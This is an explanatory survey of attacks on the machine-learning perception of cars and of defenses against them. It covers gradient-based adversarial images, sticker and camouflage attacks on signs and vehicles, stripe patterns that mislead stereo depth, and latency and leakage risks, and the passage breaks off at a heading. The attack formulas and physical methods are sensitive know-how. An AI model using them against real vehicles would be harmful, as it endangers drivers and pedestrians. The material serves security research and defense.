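# Side-channel and adversarial attacks on the machine-learning perception of cars, and their effect on system performance

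## How a car perceives, and what an attacker can change or learn

Many new cars can hold a lane, keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and brake for a pedestrian, and some cities have driverless taxis. These functions depend on perception software, which turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road, with its lanes, signs, vehicles and people. Most of this processing is done by neural networks, which are programs trained on large collections of examples. Since about 2015, security researchers have found ways to make perception software produce wrong or late results, and to learn things about it that a carmaker or a passenger would rather keep private.

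The harm a perception error causes depends partly on who is driving. The engineering society SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the usual level for assistance systems sold to private buyers, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. At level 4, the car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions. An attentive driver may catch a perception error at level 2, but at level 4 the car's own software has to catch it.

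### From camera frame to brake

Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union, divide driving software into three modules. Perception describes the surroundings, planning calculates a path through them, and control carries out the plan through the steering, motor and brakes. They also warn that carmakers release little about what is actually in their cars, so general accounts lean on academic work. One partial exception is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners fit to ordinary cars. Its developer, comma, describes the parts in *How Does openpilot Work?*

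The electronics in a car's camera set the exposure and focus, and image-processing software turns the raw sensor readings into a colour picture of the size the neural network expects. In openpilot, the software also warps the picture to correct for the angle at which the owner mounted the camera.

A detector, usually a neural network, then produces a list of candidates, each with a box around part of the picture, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Detectors evaluate many overlapping regions, so one pedestrian tends to yield a cluster of boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover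 together. Non-maximum suppression takes up to n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n candidates, so its running time depends on what is in the picture. Some newer detectors do not use this step.

The tracker links detections across frames. It gives the pedestrian an identifier, tries to keep that identifier the same from frame to frame, and estimates the pedestrian's speed and heading. Many trackers start a new track only after several detections and keep an existing track through a few missed detections. A prediction step extends the track a few seconds into the future, and the planner looks for a path and a speed that avoid a collision. In openpilot, a control loop running 100 times a second converts the plan into commands on the car's internal network, such as a command to brake.

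An attacker's error must persist through later stages of processing to affect how the car drives. In their review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how errors pass between modules in 121 studies of cars, ground robots and drones. In their worked example, an attacker injects a false vehicle into a laser scanner's readings. A phantom very close to the car would trigger hard braking at once, but placing one within five metres is difficult against modern sensors. A moving phantom at medium range is easier to inject. If it persists over many frames, the tracker gives it a track, the prediction step extends that track into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. Tracking can therefore sustain an attack that works in most frames, though it can also discard an error that appears in only one.

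In newer designs, one network performs several of these steps. openpilot's main network outputs a desired driving path alongside lane lines and the positions of cars ahead, and some research vehicles now use a single large model to plan a trajectory from camera images. Zhang and colleagues left out such designs, and most attack studies do too. Results for the modular pipeline may not apply to these designs, since they may lack a separate list of boxes to corrupt or a separate tracker to filter the error.

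### Other sensors, and how their data meet

Most automated cars use other sensors as well as cameras. LiDAR, the laser scanner in the example above, fires infrared pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is the speed of light times the elapsed time, divided by two (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *Illusion and Dazzle*). An echo from the pedestrian at 30 metres returns after 200 billionths of a second, and many echoes together form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It also measures speed and works in fog and rain, but it resolves shapes poorly. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so a person stands out from a cool road even in darkness.

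Sensor fusion combines these sources into one estimate of the surroundings. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes two main designs. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, before a network looks for objects. This lets the network learn from both sources together but requires more computation and very exact calibration. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the results. The software projects a three-dimensional LiDAR box into the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap enough.

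Combining data from several sensors, known as fusion, can stop an attack on one of them because the others still detect the pedestrian. The protection depends on how the software handles disagreements. If it brakes when any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can create a phantom by deceiving one sensor but must deceive all of them to hide a person. If it brakes only when all sensors agree, hiding a person requires deceiving just one, while creating a phantom requires deceiving them all. Khan and colleagues point out that attackers can also target the fusion rule, which few studies have tested. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 41 manipulated the input to a sensor and six attacked the fusion stage. Several studies recommend fusion as a defense against the attack they describe without testing whether it works.

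### What an attacker wants, and from where

Computer security traditionally protects a system's integrity, availability and confidentiality. *SoK* (Shen, Wang et al., 2022) applies these categories to driving software, where an attacker can aim to violate any of the three.

An attack on integrity produces a wrong output. The car may fail to detect a pedestrian, run a stop sign it missed, or stop in traffic for an obstacle that does not exist. An attack on availability delays or prevents the output; one that delays it is called a latency attack. The planner and the controller then lack the fresh description of the road that they need many times a second. An attack on confidentiality steals information, such as the car's location or the design of its neural network.

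Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed four years ago, 96.3 per cent targeted integrity, 3.7 per cent targeted confidentiality and none targeted availability. Latency attacks have appeared since, but Khan and colleagues still list only two studies under processing time.

The attacker also needs some form of access, and the cost of it varies a great deal:

- **Objects in the scene.** A sticker on a sign, a poster, a painted road surface or an oddly shaped object at the roadside reaches the car through its own camera. The attacker never touches the vehicle.
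- **Signals aimed at a sensor.** Laser pulses can add false points to a LiDAR scan, radio waves can create false radar echoes, and sound can disturb the motion sensor that stabilises a camera. The attacker needs equipment within range and often has to keep it pointed at a moving car.
- **Co-tenant software.** A co-tenant is another program on the computer that runs perception, such as an entertainment app. It shares processors or memory with the neural network, so it can compete for them and can observe how heavily the network uses them.
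- **Probes on the hardware.** With an antenna or a power meter at the chip, an attacker can record what the computer emits or consumes while the network runs. This requires possession of a car or its computer, though perhaps not the victim's. If every car of a model carries the same network, the attacker can buy one.

Shen and colleagues found that 63.0 per cent of attacks used the physical scene, 27.8 per cent used sensor signals and 11.1 per cent used software or other internal access. Some attacks used more than one.

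Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's complete design, including its weights, the numbers set by training. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals, and a gray-box attacker knows some of them. Two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 survey assumed white-box knowledge, which few outsiders would have of a production car. An attacker without it can prepare the attack on a surrogate model, a similar network of their own, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. An attacker who steals the network's design can build a closer surrogate. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists model extraction and side-channel attacks, which can steal such information, alongside attacks that mislead the network.

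### Two meanings of "side channel"

The literature on cars uses "side-channel attack" in two opposite senses. The older sense, from cryptography, is learning a secret from a device's physical behaviour. The *Side-Channel Attack* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as the sources of the leak. NIST's *side channel* entry, from a 2025 publication on AI, extends the idea to inferring a secret from any program's execution time, memory use or hardware effects.

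Shin and colleagues use the term "side-channel attack" differently, for an attack that reaches a sensor through a physical quantity other than the one it measures, such as sound against a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Such an attack injects a false reading and leaks no information. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, rejected this usage because the term already had too many meanings. They distinguished signal injection, which changes the values that a system processes, from a side channel, which reveals them.

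The confusion has a physical basis. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, note that a wire in a circuit can act as an unintended antenna in both directions. It may radiate a trace of the signal it carries, which an eavesdropper can record, or pick up an outside signal that distorts the measurement. A side-channel leak exposes information but doesn't change how the car drives, at least until someone uses what they have learned. Falsifying a reading with light, heat, sound or radio waves, more clearly called a sensor signal attack, can affect the driving directly.

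### Average case and worst case

Developers normally score a perception model on a test set, a collection of labelled images that they kept out of training. For n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a model f, the mean accuracy is

mean accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Now let S(xᵢ) stand for all the inputs that an attacker could produce from image xᵢ, the unaltered image included. The worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model is right on every one of them:

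worst-case accuracy = (1/n) · Σ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : x′ in S(xᵢ) }

Worst-case accuracy depends on S, the set of images the attacker can produce, so a worst-case figure has no definite meaning without a description of S. In many experiments, S contains all images that differ from the original by no more than a perturbation budget, such as a maximum change to any pixel. An attacker with a printed sticker has less freedom because the same sticker must work in every frame as the car approaches. A single sticker therefore can't lower accuracy further than an attacker could by altering each frame separately in the same ways.

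A test-set score does not show how well a model withstands an attacker. If a sign recogniser makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.03 per cent, provided that future images arise in the same way as the test images. An attacker breaks that condition by choosing the input. The score limits how often failures are likely to occur by chance, but does not show whether failing inputs exist or how hard they are to find. If an attacker finds a sticker that defeats the recogniser and puts it on a sign, every car that passes the sign receives an input that would otherwise be rare. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that the model gives a wrong answer or takes excessive computation to answer.

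Processing time also has an average and a worst case. A deadline is the latest moment at which an answer is still useful, and the worst-case execution time is the longest that a task can take on given hardware. A system's timing is safe only if the worst-case execution time fits within the deadline. Que, Liu and Yao (2026) use braking in *FALCON* to argue against relying on averages. If a frame is late, the software registers the pedestrian too late, however fast the other frames were. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

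Researchers timed a standard image-recognition network over 100,000 frames on several kinds of hardware. On an embedded chip with a fixed schedule of operations, the slowest frame took 1.5 times as long as the median one. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the ratio reached 4.4, and in the worst run on a data-centre graphics processor it was 23.6. The input never changed, so the variation came from the machines. On one graphics processor, the ratio rose from 1.07 to 2.13 when an unrelated program shared the chip. The content of the scene can also affect timing. One of the mapping networks they tested does more work for some inputs than others, and its slowest frame took 2.75 times as long as the median, compared with 1.11 times for a network with a fixed number of steps.

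The slowest frame in a recording gives only a lower bound on the worst-case execution time, so none of these ratios captures the true worst case. On the Orin, the maximum kept rising the longer Que and colleagues measured. Finding an upper bound requires analyzing the hardware. If an operation always takes the same number of clock cycles, its time is that number divided by the clock frequency, so 930,000 cycles at 200 megahertz take about 4.7 milliseconds whatever the camera records. But on their board, Que and colleagues could derive such a bound for only 11.6 milliseconds of each frame's work, and the full six-camera pipeline took about 1.3 seconds, far too slow for driving at speed.

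The neural network is often a small part of the delay. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median delay of 59.5 milliseconds from camera to motor command on a small wireless test vehicle, and a maximum of 308.1 milliseconds. The network accounted for 2.5 milliseconds, and sending data between devices took most of the rest. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that on larger computers, the ordinary processor has to detect each new frame, send it to the graphics processor and wait for the result, while the operating system also runs other programs. When the researchers removed the ordinary processor from this loop in a camera-to-display system, the variation in total delay fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds.

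*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested large driving models on a full-size vehicle, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The highest-scoring model met the deadline when the vehicle was parked and only the median running time of its network was counted. It missed the deadline on the road, when the whole path from camera to control was counted, and in a fifth of control steps no sufficiently recent plan was available. This happened without an attack, so a latency attack on this system would have had no timing margin to overcome.

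### The kinds of evidence

A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle does, such as a missed stop or a collision, rather than an error in one component, such as a wrong box or a late frame. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a system-level attack as successful only if the model's error passes through the later components and makes the whole system fail. Most studies do not test for this. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the papers they surveyed measured effects on driving, and the share was 7.4 per cent among papers on camera object detection.

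A model's accuracy under a successful attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and a better attack may lower that limit. A failed attack shows very little, since someone else may succeed. A proof of certified robustness sets a lower limit that holds against every attack within a stated budget. Researchers, carmakers and regulators draw on eight kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

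| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Experiments with altered images and printed objects | Can a change to the scene make a particular model answer wrongly, and how often? |
| Sensor experiments | Can light, heat, sound or radio waves falsify what a particular sensor records, and from how far away? |
| Leakage measurements | What can a co-tenant or a hardware probe learn about the network or the journey? |
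| Timing experiments | How late can an attacker make perception on particular hardware? |
| Closed-loop tests in simulation and on small vehicles | Does the error survive tracking, fusion and planning and change how the vehicle moves? |
| Tests on production cars and records from the road | Do the attacks work on cars that people can buy, and has anyone used them outside research? |
| Mathematical proofs | Within what perturbation budget can no attack change the model's answer? |
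| Safety and security standards | What must a manufacturer demonstrate, and what may it leave untested? |

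## Experiments with altered images and printed objects

A program trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each adjustment, the program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. An attacker can use the same method with the weights fixed, calculating how a slight change in each pixel of the picture would change the loss. The result, called the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the answer worse.

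### Computing an adversarial example

The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, write it as

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the network's weights, J the loss and ε the most any pixel may change. The attack changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

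Projected gradient descent is stronger because it takes many smaller steps, of size α, and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Proj[ x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y)) ]

The projection, Proj, enforces the budget. If a step moves a pixel's value more than ε from the original, Proj moves it back to the limit.

A linear model shows why a change too small to notice can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker may change each input by 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range. Raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights shifts the score by

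1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.31

If the model classifies any image with a score above zero as a stop sign, the attack changes its classification of a sign that originally scored 0.2. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only √1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.01, because most of its contributions cancel. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs, and a camera image has hundreds of thousands. Deep networks are not linear, but many respond almost linearly to small changes in their inputs.

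Chen and colleagues found a similar difference between the effects of random noise and deliberate attacks on openpilot's main network, which estimates the distance to the car ahead. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed that car. When the car was within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, a single gradient step by 18.34 metres, and Auto-PGD, a self-tuning version of projected gradient descent, by 34.45 metres. Between 20 and 40 metres, the Auto-PGD error fell to 8.43 metres, probably because a more distant car gives the attacker fewer pixels to alter.

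Their results for YOLOv8, a stop-sign detector, were the opposite. Average precision rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms, and the best score is 100 per cent. Random noise reduced it to 70.5 per cent, while Auto-PGD left it at 95.1 per cent. Random noise can't do more damage than the best possible attack within the same budget, so the 95.1 per cent probably reflects how Auto-PGD was set up more than the strength of the detector.

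The same method works on a network that outputs a number instead of a label. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues attacked networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. Their program searched for the smallest change to the image that produced the largest squared error in the angle. The headline result, a 69-fold rise in squared error, comes from the worst of 100 images. The median rise was 2.43-fold, and for a tenth of the images the rise was more than 20-fold. Because the error is squared, a 69-fold rise means the angle was about 8 times as far off, and a 2.43-fold rise means about 1.6 times. A ratio can also be large because the original error was tiny. In the paper's illustrated example, the predicted angle changed from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

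Chernikova and colleagues also tested two networks that chose only between left, straight and right. With no limit on the size of the change to the image, the attack always succeeded, but the larger network required a change about 150 times as big as the smaller one, by the usual measure of distance between two images. Two models for the same task can thus differ greatly in how hard they are to attack, even when their accuracy on unaltered images is similar (here 90 per cent for the smaller network and 86 per cent for the larger).

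All of these experiments change the image after the camera has recorded it. Chernikova and colleagues assumed an attacker who had taken over one of the car's control computers and could replace the camera's pictures on the internal network. That attacker also has to keep up with live video, but computing one altered image took about 5 seconds for the smaller network and 25 seconds for the larger. CAP-Attack, a newer method in Chen and colleagues' comparison, saves time by reusing the alteration from one frame to the next and adjusting it as the car ahead moves and changes size in the image. The average error it caused within 20 metres was 29.62 metres, a little less than Auto-PGD's.

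### Stop signs, from classifier to detector

An attacker without access to the car's electronics has to change the scene itself, which is harder. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) listed the obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The camera's distance and angle and the light change constantly. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. A change of a few brightness levels may be too faint for the camera to record, and a printer can't reproduce every colour.

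Their method deals with these obstacles in one optimisation, which searches for a sticker pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the first term keeps the pattern small and on the sign. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The last term averages the loss J over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, which are photographs and computer-made variations with different distances, angles and lighting. Tᵢ moves and rotates the pattern to match the sign in each picture. J measures how far the output of the network f is from y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants, so here the program lowers it. A pattern that works in only one picture lowers the average only a little, so the search favours patterns that work in most of them, though these need a larger and more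 visible change. Later papers call this averaging "expectation over transformation".

Eykholt and colleagues put stickers shaped like graffiti on a real stop sign to make a network classify it as a "speed limit 45" sign. This worked in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they examined from a moving car. On a second network, stickers succeeded in 80 per cent of stationary tests and 87.5 per cent of video frames. The researchers had built both networks themselves and knew everything about them. Both networks were classifiers, which only label an image already cropped to the sign.

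A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported a test of the published pictures and videos on two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. This is less surprising given that nobody had designed the stickers to fool a detector. To do that, an attacker has to suppress every candidate box around the sign, not just change one label.

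The word "currently" in that title proved necessary by the following summer, when *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers optimised against a version of YOLO with full knowledge of its weights. Each video frame counts as a trial, and an attack succeeds if the detector reports no stop sign in that frame.

| Pattern on the stop sign | Indoors | Outdoors |
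|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) |
| Two rectangular stickers | 210 of 247 frames (85.0%) | 146 of 230 frames (63.5%) |

Indoors, the two stickers worked as well as the poster. Outdoors, both were less effective, with a larger drop for the stickers. The same paper describes a pattern that makes the detector report a stop sign where there is none. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) extended both kinds of attack to newer detectors and other objects, hiding cars as well as signs and making detectors report people and traffic lights that weren't there. It also scored each attack by the share of video frames in which it worked, which has become a convention. Other experiments have since tested whether such signs also defeat a complete driving system or a commercial car.

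### Smaller patches and whole-car camouflage

Drivers and road crews can easily spot stickers across the middle of a stop sign. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) confined the alteration to a thin ring along the sign's edge, on average less than a tenth of the picture, and trained a second network to generate patterns that match the sign's colour and texture. In digital tests on 265 images of Chinese road signs, the best success rates against four classifiers were between 80 and 92 per cent. A wider ring worked better but began to cover the sign's symbols.

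The printed test was less demanding than its results suggest. Ji and colleagues took the altered signs that had transferred best between models, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The classifier they had used to generate the patterns misclassified 78.3 per cent of the photographs, and the error rate fell with distance. A 20-centimetre print photographed from 1.5 metres appears as large as a 60-centimetre sign photographed from 4.5 metres. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 4.5 metres in a third of a second, so it should have braked long before reaching that point. The photographs were also cropped to the sign before classification, so, as with the first stop-sign stickers, the altered signs did not have to get past a detector.

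Many newer perception systems merge the images from all of a car's cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings from above, and look for objects on that grid. A pattern meant to disrupt the detection of a car has to work from every side and in more than one camera at once. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues addressed this in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026) by covering the whole vehicle with a pattern.

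Using a driving simulator, they produced each scene twice, once with the target car and once without it. Their program compared the two grids and adjusted the paint until the grid with the car resembled the grid of the empty road, rather than trying to lower the detector's confidence directly. The car influences only about 3 per cent of the grid, and the camouflage had almost no effect when the program compared the whole grid. When it compared only the part around the car, average precision (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.618 to 0.191 on the model they had used for the design. The best earlier camouflage, designed for single cameras, only lowered it to 0.559.

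Scores varied considerably around that average. Lyu and colleagues broke the simulated results down by the direction and distance of the camouflaged car, with 40 scenes for each combination. At 180 degrees and 15 metres, the score was 0.641, slightly above the overall score for a car in normal paint, so the camouflage had no effect. At 180 degrees and 40 metres, the score was 0.001.

They also wrapped a full-size Audi in the printed pattern and used a six-camera rig to collect 150 samples each of the car in normal paint, an older camouflage and the new one. The attack succeeded on a sample if the detector found the car in normal paint but not in camouflage. This happened in 49.6 per cent of samples with the new pattern and 30.0 per cent with the older one. The pattern is computed to fit the shape of one model of car, so it must be recomputed for any other model.

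Lyu and colleagues report that a smaller patch on the vehicle barely affects bird's-eye-view detectors, which scored 0.601 with the patch and 0.618 with normal paint. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a study with funding from the US Department of Transportation, found a much larger effect. Their patches reduced a bird's-eye-view detector's score from 0.22 to 0.00 for cars and from 0.14 to 0.00 for pedestrians. The two results are compatible because the studies prepared their patches differently. Xie and colleagues optimised theirs against the detector under test and inserted them digitally into simulated pictures, so printing and lighting could not weaken them. Lyu and colleagues used a published patch without adapting it to their models. Their result is a fair comparison of ready-made patterns,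 but it doesn't show that small patches can't work. The detector in Xie and colleagues' study, however, already performed poorly without an attack, scoring only 0.22 for cars.

Xie and colleagues also tested a detector that combines the current frame with the previous one. The score for cars was 0.15 when the patch appeared only in the latest frame and 0.00 when it appeared in every frame. Using earlier frames thus helps somewhat against a momentary disturbance, but a patch stuck to the back of a car appears in every frame.

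### Stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in nearly the same place. The offset in pixels is called the disparity, d, and the distance is

z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the space between the lenses. To find d, the software takes a small piece of the left picture and looks along the same row of the right picture for the piece that matches it best.

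If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a piece of it that matches at disparity d also matches nearly as well at d + s, d − s and so on (Xing, Cao and colleagues, *DepthVanish*, 2025). For a camera with f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.12 metres, an obstacle at 10 metres has a disparity of 12 pixels. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image, the software may match them at 8 pixels and calculate a distance of 15 metres, or at 16 pixels and calculate 7.5 metres. The overestimate is larger than the underestimate because distance is inversely proportional to disparity.

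In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can control this error fairly precisely using simple repeating patterns, without machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found the same weakness in two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a second commercial camera and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. The weakness is therefore not specific to neural networks. It comes from the matching itself, which an explanation in terms of loss and gradient would miss.

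*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, causing the perception system to place part of the vehicle closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that a fence with regular stripes can cause the same mistake with no attacker present.

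Xing and colleagues had found plain repetition much less effective a year earlier. In their tests, a neural network estimated the distance to a patch of repeated texture at 7 metres as 7.1 metres, but gave 14.1 for a patch with gaps between the repeated elements. They then optimised texture and gaps together, and in digital tests one network judged 97 per cent of the patch's pixels to be far too distant. For repeated texture taken from earlier whole-image attacks and cut down to a patch, the figure was 8 per cent at most. Differences between the two studies' networks and patterns may partly explain the disagreement, as may Bhupathiraju and colleagues' use of the way a particular camera samples and aligns its pictures.

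Printing again weakened the effect. Xing and colleagues report smaller depth errors for printed patches than for digital ones. They attribute the difference to changes in lighting and to their procedure of taking the left and right pictures one after the other with a single phone. The patches also misled a commercial depth camera, which takes both pictures at once.

### Transfer to other models

Most of the success rates cited so far are for white-box attacks. An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can try to query it instead. SimBA, which Chen and colleagues include in their comparison, makes one small random change to the image at a time and keeps it if the model's confidence in the correct answer drops. It needs no gradient, but it needs many attempts and a readable score after each, and an attacker gets neither from a car driving past a sign. The remaining option is to develop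 the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target, and several of the studies above measured how much the success rate drops as a result.

| Attack and measure | Prepared on | Result on that model | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed edge patches, share of photographs misread (Ji and colleagues) | A small sign classifier | 78.3% | 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7% |
| Camouflaged Audi, share of samples missed (Lyu and colleagues) | BEVFormer-base | 49.6% | 47.0%, 64.4% and 42.1% |
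| The same camouflage in simulation, average precision | BEVFormer-base | 0.618 → 0.191 | 0.721 → 0.285 (BEVFormer-small), 0.514 → 0.381 (BEVFormer-tiny) |
| Digital patches in simulation, average precision for cars (Xie and colleagues) | BEVDet4D | 0.00 under attack | 0.24 → 0.07 (BEVFormer) |

The edge patches' success rate fell by between a third and nearly half on unfamiliar classifiers. The camouflage's mean success rate on the three other detectors was 51.18 per cent, a little higher than on the model it was designed for. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to attacking the bird's-eye grid, which all the detectors have, although detectors differ in how they turn it into boxes. A pattern that removes the car from one model's grid tends to weaken it in another's. When the researchers attacked the detection scores instead, as earlier work had done, the pattern was weak on every model.

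The patterns also transfer unevenly between models. In the digital tests, Ji and colleagues' patterns transferred at rates of up to 74 per cent, but those from the three larger networks did poorly against the small sign classifier. The researchers suspect that differences in architecture are the cause, and they note that there is no generally accepted explanation of why such perturbations work at all.

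These figures give some idea of what an attacker gains by stealing a model. Knowing the target exactly would have raised the edge patches' success rate from an average of 47 per cent to 78 per cent, but would not have improved the camouflage's success rate. The comparisons are limited, though, because the "unknown" models are published research networks. Several come from the same family as the surrogate, and in the simulated tests Lyu and colleagues had first retrained them all on the same 500 scenes. A production network with private training data may well differ more from the surrogate than any of them does.

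### Adversarial training and input filters

The most direct defense is to put adversarial examples into the training set. In its standard form, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack from the beginning of this section, with L as the loss. For each training image, the program finds the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these altered images instead of the clean ones. The program has to search for new attacks as the weights change, so this kind of training takes a lot of computation.

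Chen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by making the attacked images once, in advance. After training on a mixture of four attacks, openpilot's network had an average error of 5.84 metres under Auto-PGD for cars within 20 metres, down from 34.45. Training on a single attack could help a network cope with that attack but make it more vulnerable to another. A stop-sign detector trained only on sticker-type patterns scored 40.8 per cent against the fast gradient sign method, compared with 72.7 per cent for the detector without this training.

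Lyu and colleagues retrained their bird's-eye-view models on 500 scenes with the camouflaged car. The main model recovered almost completely, from 0.191 to 0.615, but a smaller one reached only 0.479, compared with 0.721 on normal paint. One of the models that mark out vehicles on the grid scored higher on the camouflaged car after retraining (0.614) than it originally had on a normal one (0.509). It appears to have learned to recognise this particular camouflage, which was the same in training and testing although the scenes differed.

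Chen and colleagues warn that adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images, but neither they nor Lyu and colleagues give a clean score for the retrained models. The closest substitute is Chen and colleagues' test with random noise, which barely affected the original network. After mixed training, the network underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by 43 metres on average in that test. Under the three actual attacks, the error at the same range stayed below 1.5 metres, so the 43-metre error may reflect a fault in the noise test rather than a general loss of accuracy.

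Filters clean up the picture before it reaches the network and don't change the network itself. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised the stop-sign detector's score under random noise from 70.5 to 94.6 per cent. It made almost no difference against sticker-type patterns (89.0 and 89.5 per cent), presumably because a sticker is far larger than the neighbourhood. Randomly resizing and padding the picture cut the Auto-PGD error within 20 metres to 5.04 metres, but it also caused errors of more than 20 metres for distant cars, even when the only disturbance was harmless noise. A diffusion model, which can redraw a damaged picture using what it has learned about pictures in general, did well on both tasks. However, it took one to two seconds per image, compared with about 20 milliseconds for the simple filters. A car at 50 kilometres an hour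 travels 14 to 28 metres in one to two seconds.

Lyu and colleagues tried filters against their camouflage and also measured the clean cost.

| Filter, strongest setting tested | Score with normal paint | Score with camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.191 |
| Smoothing the camera images | 0.612 | 0.283 |
| Smoothing the bird's-eye grid | 0.482 | 0.121 |
| JPEG compression | 0.620 | 0.113 |

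Only smoothing the camera images helped, and it helped slightly. Compression did not reduce detection of the normal car, but it made the camouflaged one even harder to detect.

None of these attackers knew about the defense, and one who did would find the system easier to attack than the figures indicate. If a filter g stands in front of the network f, the attacker can compute the gradient of J(f(g(x)), y) instead of J(f(x), y). If the filter has no usable gradient, the attacker may be able to substitute a smooth approximation of it. If the filter is random, the attacker can average over many random draws, as a sticker's designer averages over angles and lighting. If the network has been retrained, the attacker can run the attack again on the new weights. Chen and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues tried none of these methods, so their recovered scores are upper limits on what the defenses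 achieve, and the true values may be much lower.

For stereo depth, Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that the leading existing defenses failed. They propose using the similarity scores from the matching step to detect when several distances fit almost equally well, then suppressing the suspect estimate. Their method also covers the striped fence, which training against attackers is not designed to handle.

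### What a share of frames leaves open

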